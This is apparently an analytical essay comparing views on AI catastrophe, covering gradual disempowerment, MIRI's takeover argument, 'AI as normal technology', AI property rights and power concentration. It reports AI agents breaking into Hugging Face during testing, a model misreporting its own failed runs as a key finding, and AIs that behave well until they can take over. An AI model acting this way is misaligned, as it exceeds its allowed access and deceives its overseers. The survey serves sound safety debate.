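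Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and labour's share of national output has been around 60 per cent for over a century, according to the paper. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do, and AI may be able to do both.

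On this view, dependence on AI could become dangerous even without superintelligence. Employers have reason to replace staff with AI that does the job equally well for less money, and firms that keep people on may lose business to those that do not. Young people then have less reason to train for jobs that they expect to disappear, which leaves employers even more reliant on AI. Strikes also lose their force when AI can do the strikers' work. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while more and more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

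Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. It also limited what rulers could do, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An automated force would have no such ties to the crowd, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it begins.

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such beliefs going and help people find more effective ways to exploit human weaknesses. The paper gives a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines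 of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it so easily.

### A state funded by AI profits

These losses can spread from one area to another. Suppose a country gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. AI takes over most of the work, so the government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. At first, people may be better off. But the government no longer loses revenue when its citizens are ill or badly educated, and it loses a great deal if the AI companies leave. The citizens now depend on the government for money, and if it cuts their payments or postpones an election, they cannot put pressure on it by going on strike.

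Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway has remained a democracy, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

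Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state, just when the state has less reason to listen to them. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and winning over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. If people come to see human workers and officials as an unnecessary expense, fewer of them will vote to protect those jobs. Losing economic power therefore weakens people's influence over politics and culture, which makes the economic power harder to regain.

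This argument differs from Christiano's mainly in that it requires no coordinated power-seeking, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Part I of *What failure looks like* depends on systems that pursue poor proxies for what people want, and Part II depends on systems that seek influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* requires only that companies, governments and individuals have good reasons of their own to replace people with AI. The argument therefore does not need condition (2), that the systems' aims differ from the intended ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That description fits Part I, but Part II ends in a sudden collapse.

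### Ownership

The researcher Tom Davidson makes some of the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that human wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition between many copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson adds that competition doesn't force anyone to let AI own property, since a person can let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the profits.

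In a comment replying to Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit wrote that property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, and that income can belong to someone in name only. For example, British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The early kings could spend it, but today's king has very little say over it. Another reader objected that the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

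Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so he did not see why it would become more fragile. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nobody's work were worth anything, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Davidson also suggests a way to make people less dependent on yearly payments from the state. The government could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would protect people if the government stopped handing out money, but not if it seized their investments.

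Ownership is also very unequal. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and he thinks AI could give them enormous power. He finds this much more plausible than all humans losing power. If developers solve the technical problem of alignment, he guesses that total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing.

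### Votes and AI advisers

Voters could also resist. If people were going hungry while the economy served machines, a politician should be able to win an election by promising to change that. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws, and the laws might become too complicated for voters to judge. AI would also produce much of the culture that shapes what voters want. They doubt that direct democracy would solve the problem, because it would leave governments more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

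Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that critics keep shifting the problem from one institution to another. When he says that people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state may stop listening, they rely on democratic institutions and culture. He finds each answer reasonable on its own, but thinks they all overlook that the same cause weakens all three. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one institution to rescue the others. It does not prove that all of them will fail, because institutions that still work fairly well may also help keep one another working.

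Davidson puts more weight on AI advisers. If developers solve alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could have truthful, superhuman AI advisers that would warn them before they lost control. Only a few dozen people would have to reach an agreement. Ordinary citizens could also have AI systems to represent their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates as a possible remedy. Davidson thinks it might even be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

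Kulveit doubts that such an adviser would belong to its user. A powerful company or government would probably have built it, and how they built it would determine whose interests it served. By the time superhuman advisers existed, weaker AI would already have made people less important to those institutions. In his reply to Davidson, he also asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might do no more than approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals.

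Philosophers have had a similar argument about personal AI advisers. Queloz warned that the advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it. But a company that profits from influencing its users has a reason not to, so the proposal also needs someone with the power to enforce it.

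The case for AI advisers is weaker if AI is only about as capable as people, because leaders already have able human advisers and sometimes ignore them. Davidson himself describes how this could happen with AI. Companies might sell systems that flatter their users because users prefer them, and governments might want AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. With about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, it would be hard to agree on limits. In this scenario, people have to use AI systems that pass on a tiny part of the value they create and use the rest for their own purposes, although none seeks power. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change was unlikely.

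### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of human influence leads to further losses, but largely omit the political opposition these losses would provoke. In the 1810s, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and in the 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But they could grow, especially as many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

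Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way in every country. He suggests that the European Union's social protections might soften the effects of job losses, and that China's government could control how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge. They fear that the countries where people have the least control would then have the most powerful economies.

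The Luddites' direct effect was brief, and AI may give governments better ways to suppress unrest than they had in 1812. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. Other workers will have the same kind of power only while their employers need them. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, and suggests leaving much of the work until later, when AI can help. If people wait until then, they may understand the danger better but have less power to do anything about it.

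Jedlička imagines a struggle between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost their work to it. This might lead to limits on AI if it happened while society could still manage without it. If it broke out later, it could be the kind of crisis that Christiano expects to set off a collapse.

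## The view that the danger begins above human level

The arguments from numbers and from dependence both concern a world where AI is roughly as capable as people. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, argues that AI will pass quickly through human level to superintelligence, and that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

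### How long AI would stay near human level

MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at human ability, which depends partly on accidents of biology. For example, the birth canal limits the size of babies' heads, and therefore their brains, and a much wider canal would make walking difficult. Engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. And once AI can do AI research, each improvement may help to produce the next, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

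In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Another program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human after three days.

MIRI also claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as, or very soon after, it can do the task at all. A reader objected that this was false of chess, essay writing and computer programming, among other things. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better than all of them. Go took about eight years, counting from the passable programs of 2009. Its progress looks quick only when measured from the point at which programs could challenge professionals, who are already near the top of the human range. A defender of the essay accepted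 that the wording was exaggerated and proposed a milder claim, that people usually cannot compete within a handful of years after AI catches up with professionals. This is easier to defend, but it allows for several years of roughly human-level AI.

### Extinction as a side effect

The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes with them, but it keeps playing to win. MIRI thinks any system that can complete long, difficult tasks must be similarly persistent. Since developers do not know how to choose the aim that training produces, a superintelligence would probably pursue something nobody intended. Almost any such aim would be easier to achieve with more resources and control.

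People need air, water, food and sunlight, and the matter and energy in these have other uses. A superintelligence indifferent to people would have no reason to leave them enough. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a building site, which the builders destroy without having anything against it. If the superintelligence built self-replicating machines, their heat and waste might make Earth uninhabitable within months. It might also kill people deliberately, without hostility, to prevent them from building a second superintelligence with different aims.

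A superintelligence might do better by trading with people, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and they slaughtered surplus horses for glue.

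To show that such a system could win a conflict, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, and so do about 200 years of work a week. It calls this a minimum. It accepts that experiments would not run 10,000 times faster, but expects the scientists to work like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. They could also run quicker experiments by using very small machines or engineered microbes.

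This partly answers the objection about slow factories and medical trials, but the figure of 10,000 times human speed is doubtful. MIRI bases it on the speed of transistors, but a system with fast transistors can still think slowly if each thought takes an enormous number of steps. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do programming that takes a human an hour. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that would take it between 17 minutes and nearly three hours. Later systems may be much faster, but they would need an enormous speedup to reach 10,000 times human speed.

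Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he suggests that an AI only just able to take over might kill more people than a vastly superior one, because it might have to kill people to achieve its aims when the stronger system could achieve them without doing so. He also thinks the book's arguments that AI would have badly wrong aims work much better for extremely capable systems than for barely superhuman ones.

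### What becomes of numbers and dependence

If MIRI is right, several of the six conditions for catastrophe need no separate argument. One superintelligence could do enough harm alone, so the number of copies a company could run would hardly matter, nor would whether many systems failed at once. People could not stop it even if they had kept every skill and institution they have now. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether developers can give it the right aim. This helps to explain how MIRI's leaders put the probability of catastrophe above 90 per cent, when combining six separately uncertain conditions would give a much lower figure.

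Society's dependence on AI plays a small part in this argument. MIRI expects AI to become harder to shut down as the economy comes to rely on it, and thinks a superintelligence might make itself indispensable while waiting for a chance to act. But on this view, a society that did not rely on AI would be in nearly as much danger.

The story told in the book is less extreme. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that its AIs cannot improve themselves much, and become vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument does not require an intelligence explosion. Harms was answering Clara Collier, who had written in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that everything in the book rested on an intelligence explosion. In a comment on his reply, she withdrew the strongest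 form of that claim but maintained that the story makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. If she is wrong, the book is partly about AI not far above human level, and its argument is closer to Karnofsky's than it first appears.

### What weaker systems can teach

MIRI also doubts that experience with human-level AI would make superintelligence safe. People usually master a technology by making mistakes and correcting them, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. MIRI compares testing an AI that has no chance of taking over to testing whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Like Christiano's influence-seekers, an AI with the wrong aim would behave well until it could take over.

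Yudkowsky thinks gradual progress would not remove this problem. In the discussion of *The Problem*, he compared AI to a dragon growing in a city. Its owners can learn a lot while it is small, but one day it will be able to burn the city down, and what they have learned must be right the first time it matters. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. He then imagined 24 things changing between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If careful engineers saw early signs of 12 and thought of six more, the remaining six would still surprise them.

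Shlegeris answered that this argument is too abstract to show that safeguards would probably fail. He noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the many differences between the two places. He agreed that the change would be very dangerous if the AI were working against its developers, because they might notice only when it was about to succeed. Otherwise, he saw much less reason to expect safeguards to stop working just as an AI became able to take over.

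Harms thinks work on present systems has some use but will not be enough. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, engineers could draw on what they knew about spacecraft, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it.

### A few years with human-level AI

Shlegeris complains that the book slides from one claim to a stronger one. He has some sympathy with the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But the world may be different by the time anyone builds it. Companies may have had years of experience with powerful AI, and researchers will be more used to seeing it do harmful things they did not intend.

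He had made the same point in the discussion of *The Problem*. If roughly human-level AI existed for several years, everyone would see how important AI was. Researchers could study when such systems become misaligned, have them do large amounts of safety research, and give them work that they would not trust to a superintelligence. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. Another participant thought that a three-year stage near human level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

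Others found this far too hopeful. One reader of Shlegeris's review described the plan as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. A defender of *The Problem* thought the hopeful proposals would tend to fail together, so having many of them added little.

A longer human-level stage could also make things worse. The systems might have unintended aims, and Shlegeris thinks people could hand over control to AI much weaker than the superintelligence in the book. Dependence on AI takes years to build, so most human institutions would still be intact if superintelligence arrived after a few months. Ten years would give safety researchers time to work, but it would also give everyone else time to lose the skills and staff needed to manage without AI. Karnofsky's and Christiano's arguments therefore matter most if MIRI is wrong about how quickly superintelligence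 would follow.

### Uneven ability in late 2026

MIRI advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It expected weaker systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and the systems of late 2026 fit that description well.

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the AI's proof. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived.

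The results are different for office work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch AI's general capability index.

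*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the failures in an earlier round of the same test. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it communicated very little. The models did better at clearly defined tasks. Hong and colleagues had dropped one of these, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

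Freelance projects show a similar gap, though it is closing quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent matched or beat a professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test first came out.

Models also differ in what they are good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Yet in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still judged it bad at software engineering.

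Whether any of these systems is human-level depends on how much of the work it must be able to do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and finds Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He had it recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the result would have taken people months, but the first version was joyless, and Fable did not detect this until he told it. Fable 5.2 does not qualify if human-level AI must be able to do roughly any task that a skilled person could do remotely, because Epoch AI's tasks are that kind of work.

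By this stricter definition, a system becomes human-level only when its weakest skills reach human level. By then, its strongest skills will be far above those of most people, as they already are in mathematics. There may never be an AI that merely matches people at everything, and the copies in Karnofsky's argument would be stranger, and in some ways more formidable, than a population of ordinary professionals.

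In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the same unevenness to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that AI's skills are so unlike a person's that it will not pass from human level to superhuman at a single moment, so there will be no distinct "before" and "after". But an AI system would not need to be better than people at everything to take over. If it gained the few skills it needed at different times, people might find it harder to tell when the danger had begun.

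Some dangers could therefore arrive before human-level AI does. An agent could break into a power station's computers even if it couldn't tell a good chart from a bad one. Poor judgement may make a takeover less likely, since a takeover would probably take long and careful planning, but it makes a breakdown more likely. An AI that mistakes its own faulty settings for a discovery could do great damage if it were ordering a country's hospital supplies and no one was checking its work.

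## The view that diverging AI is manageable, or not the main danger

A faulty AI can ruin a country's hospital supplies only if somebody puts it in charge of them and stops checking its work. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that organisations will do this as quickly or as carelessly as others warn. Other critics think that AI will have much the same aims as people, or that AIs with different aims could still live peacefully with humans. Some critics worry more about AI that does exactly what its makers want.

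### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. They argue that a new AI model likewise changes little until companies have built products with it and other organisations have learned to use them.

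The delays are longest where mistakes do the most harm. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The medical software company Epic tried a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it caught in the tests were ones a doctor had already noticed.

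Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving, but they think people can limit a system's power without limiting its ability. A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when some measurement passes a safe limit. For instance, a fixed rule could have kept a month of essential drugs in every hospital storeroom, whatever the ordering agent decided. Kapoor and Narayanan see little use in having a person approve every action, because either the person ends up approving everything or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

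Kapoor and Narayanan also think that a system with badly wrong aims would fail long before anyone gave it an important job. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. A system might behave well only until it had power, but they regard such deception as "a mere engineering problem". Engineers can look inside a system as well as watch what it does, and they can use other AI to help.

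For these reasons Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Research might similarly show that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

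The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that the boldest users of AI will set the pace, and that Kapoor and Narayanan looked only at the most cautious. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement, even though hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. AI companies face little regulation and are better than anyone at using their own products.

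The two sides also read the history of self-driving cars differently. Kapoor and Narayanan use it to show how slowly AI learns tasks that are dangerous to practise, since the cars took over two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because AI needed so much data to learn, and better AI may need less.

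Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. This is a large gap, since armed forces could give AI the means to do great harm without waiting for the rest of the economy. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and no modern hospital could now manage for long without it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is normal.

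The sepsis tool also fits poorly with the claim that faulty systems fail early. It passed its tests, and people discovered the fault only after it was being used on real patients. The damage was limited, partly because doctors were still making their own diagnoses.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reconsidered their view at length after AI agents misbehaved during testing, above all when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was developing and testing a model, before its release. They had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could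 improve in fields such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that more of any additional money should go to control than to alignment. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI had not used them properly. But they no longer describe control as a matter of applying old security practices to a new product. They now expect that controlling more capable agents will require new methods, and that companies will need better tools and different internal rules to make sure staff use them. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

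They also find some support for their original view. The public learned about these "rogue" agents while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce even though the harm was small.

The admission about precautions damages the argument most of the three. The original argument relied on organisations to test AI carefully before trusting it, and the organisations that understood AI best did not. Hospitals and airlines may well do better, because they have regulators and long experience of accidents. But the most capable systems run first inside AI companies, and slow adoption elsewhere makes no difference there, much as the AI Futures Project had argued.

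Kapoor and Narayanan had already narrowed their claim in another way in May 2026, when they explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about slow adoption concerned jobs and the economy. An attacker using AI does not have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Safety from attackers therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with unexpected trouble.

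Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and describe alignment as one defence among many. Resilience was already central to their advice to governments in 2025. Like Christiano, they think that safety depends on society's ability to recover, but they are much more hopeful than he is that people can keep that ability.

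Kapoor and Narayanan's deepest disagreement with the AI Futures Project remains unresolved. That group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to get round most of the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Kapoor and colleagues now take this possibility seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much more slowly at open-ended ones.

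### Aims learned from people

Outside controls matter less if a system already has roughly human aims. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue, much as Amodei does, that a system that learns by imitating human writing will probably pick up something like human aims. Older arguments about AI risk were often based on the assumption that an AI's aim would be a random draw from all possible aims, very few of which would be compatible with human survival.

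The older arguments also assumed that a capable AI would pursue its aim without limit. In one of Nick Bostrom's examples, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. Language models have become very good at reasoning, yet they do not seem to maximise anything.

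The researcher Katja Grace questioned the same assumption before ChatGPT existed, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She describes a range of systems that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much further along the range keeps a room at exactly 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and eventually running a mining empire. Only systems near the far end have reason to seek control over everything. Grace thinks many useful systems could fall well short of that end. These "weak pseudo-agents", as she calls them, tend to bring about some result in familiar situations but do not search for strange new ways to achieve it.

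In a world of such systems, an AI with the job of making Walmart profitable would act like a person with that job. It would make plans and study the market, but it would not invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brain. Grace also expects customers to prefer such systems, just as employers usually prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If relentless systems tend to do damage, fewer people will want to buy them. She accepts that the market would still produce more relentless systems than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyer.

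An AI's aims don't have to be perfect either. People disagree about what a good future would look like, even after careful thought, and an AI whose aims fell within that range of disagreement might be no worse than a human stranger in the same position. So the important question is whether its aims are close enough to human ones.

Grace suspects that the divergence between AI and human values could be very small. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one of them could ruin the future. An AI that did not understand boredom, for example, might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face also looks wrong without a nose, but AI that learns from photographs almost never leaves the nose out, as a child drawing from memory might. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but such failures were rare, and she thinks developers could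 make them rarer. She thinks that if AI learned her values as well as it learned faces, it might act on them better than she does.

This is a good answer to the claim that any error in an AI's aims must be disastrous. But everyone can see when a face has turned to green goo, while a wrong aim may be invisible until a system is in a situation its developers never tested. The hospital agent's aim was very close to the intended one, because reported shortages and real shortages usually rise and fall together. But it differed in a direction that led the agent to neglect exactly those patients whose nurses did not complain. A system that only pretends to have the right aim, as Christiano's influence-seekers do, would be worse, because its real aim could be almost anything. Grace herself identifies this possibility.

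Developers have also changed how they train AI since she wrote. Recent models first learn to imitate text, then are rewarded for reaching correct answers to hard problems. Salib and Goldstein compare this later training to that of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games using strategies that people sometimes couldn't understand. The more this later training shapes a model, the less its early training on human writing can reassure us about its aims.

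Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply differently. They accept that an AI might be a bundle of habits with no single aim to maximise, but they argue that it would be useless for difficult work unless it could plan, and a system that plans can work out that power is useful. Training also preserves habits because they work, and some of these may involve gaining power. Both add that many people would probably take control of humanity if they could do so safely, although people are not single-minded maximisers either.

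That last remark weakens the argument from human-like aims. Most people can live together peacefully partly because no one person is strong enough to ignore everybody else. Grace notes that even particularly evil people usually behave tolerably because it is in their interests. She thinks the same incentives would still have some effect on a more capable AI, but for a narrower range of aims.

### Making peace worth more than conflict

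Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to create such incentives deliberately. They expect people and AIs to compete for scarce resources, as people do with one another, even if the AIs are fairly human-like and well aligned. Each side could gain by cooperating, but might also gain by overpowering the other. Salib and Goldstein think the outcome will depend on what each side expects the other to do, so people's treatment of AIs may affect how AIs treat them.

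They therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and bring certain kinds of lawsuits. They defend the proposal at length in the academic paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The rights are meant to keep people safe, so the argument does not depend on whether an AI can suffer or has any moral claim to own property.

Some invented numbers show how rights of this kind could change the outcome. Suppose people and AIs are about equally strong, and each side must choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The table gives the value of each result to the side choosing.

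| Choice | If the other side holds back | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Hold back, with trade | 80 | 0 |
| Attack | 60 | 30 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the other stays peaceful, and 30 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both sides reason this way, so they fight and get 30 each instead of the 50 each they would have had at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

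Enforceable contracts change the first column. An AI that can own what it earns has a reason to keep selling its work, and people have a reason to keep buying it. If this raises the value of peace to 80, a side does better by holding back when it expects the other to hold back, but it still does better by attacking first when it expects an attack. With these figures, holding back is the better choice only for a side that is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will do the same. Trade therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Each side also needs reasons to trust the other, and courts that had protected AI property for many years might provide some.

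These numbers apply only if neither side can win without heavy losses. If AIs could take over with hardly any losses and do all the work that people had done for them, attacking might be worth 95 to them, and trade worth 80 would no longer keep the peace. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing about takeover in general, think an AI with almost any open-ended aim would benefit greatly from disempowering humanity, and would lose little by doing so if it were sufficiently superior. Their argument is close to MIRI's reply that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

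The bargain also fails at the other extreme, where people could switch off every AI without losing anything. They would then have little reason to respect AIs' property, and AIs could not rely on their promises. The bargain suits a period when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people, for example to keep the power stations running. AI of roughly human ability might fit this description better than superintelligence.

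Such a period may not last. If AIs are becoming stronger every year, they can keep their contracts until they could win a fight with few losses. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the AIs have a reason to expect that attack. A lasting peace would need either a balance of power that changed slowly or some way for the stronger side to commit in advance to keeping the peace.

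Property rights would also give AIs some of the means to gain power. Karnofsky expected his copies to earn money and rent more computers with it, which these rights would make legal. Davidson's reassurance that people would still own the machines, and so receive their income, would be much weaker if the machines could own themselves. Salib and Goldstein are prepared to give AIs some power so that the AIs have something to lose, while Kapoor and Narayanan want to keep power away from AI systems.

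Contracts would not help with a breakdown either. The hospital's ordering agent was not competing with the patients for resources and had no use for money of its own, so giving it a legal right to own property would not have kept the storerooms stocked.

### AI that does serve its makers

Even if people and AI were at peace, people could still use AI against one another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma. If developers build extremely capable AI with the wrong aims, it may take control from humanity. If they give it the aims they want, whoever controls it may use it to take control from everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom they quote, thinks people with a near-monopoly of aligned AI might have "power that is far superior to that provided by any technology today".

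Preventing AI from diverging can make large-scale misuse easier, because such misuse requires control over the AI. A would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with AI systems that ignore orders or pursue other goals. Sharing aligned AI widely does not obviously help, because anyone who has it might try to dominate the rest.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as AI that is better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, but the argument also works for human-level AI if there is enough of it. Reliable copies of such an AI would take part in a coup that soldiers and officials might refuse to join, and they would not need to be smarter than the people they replaced.

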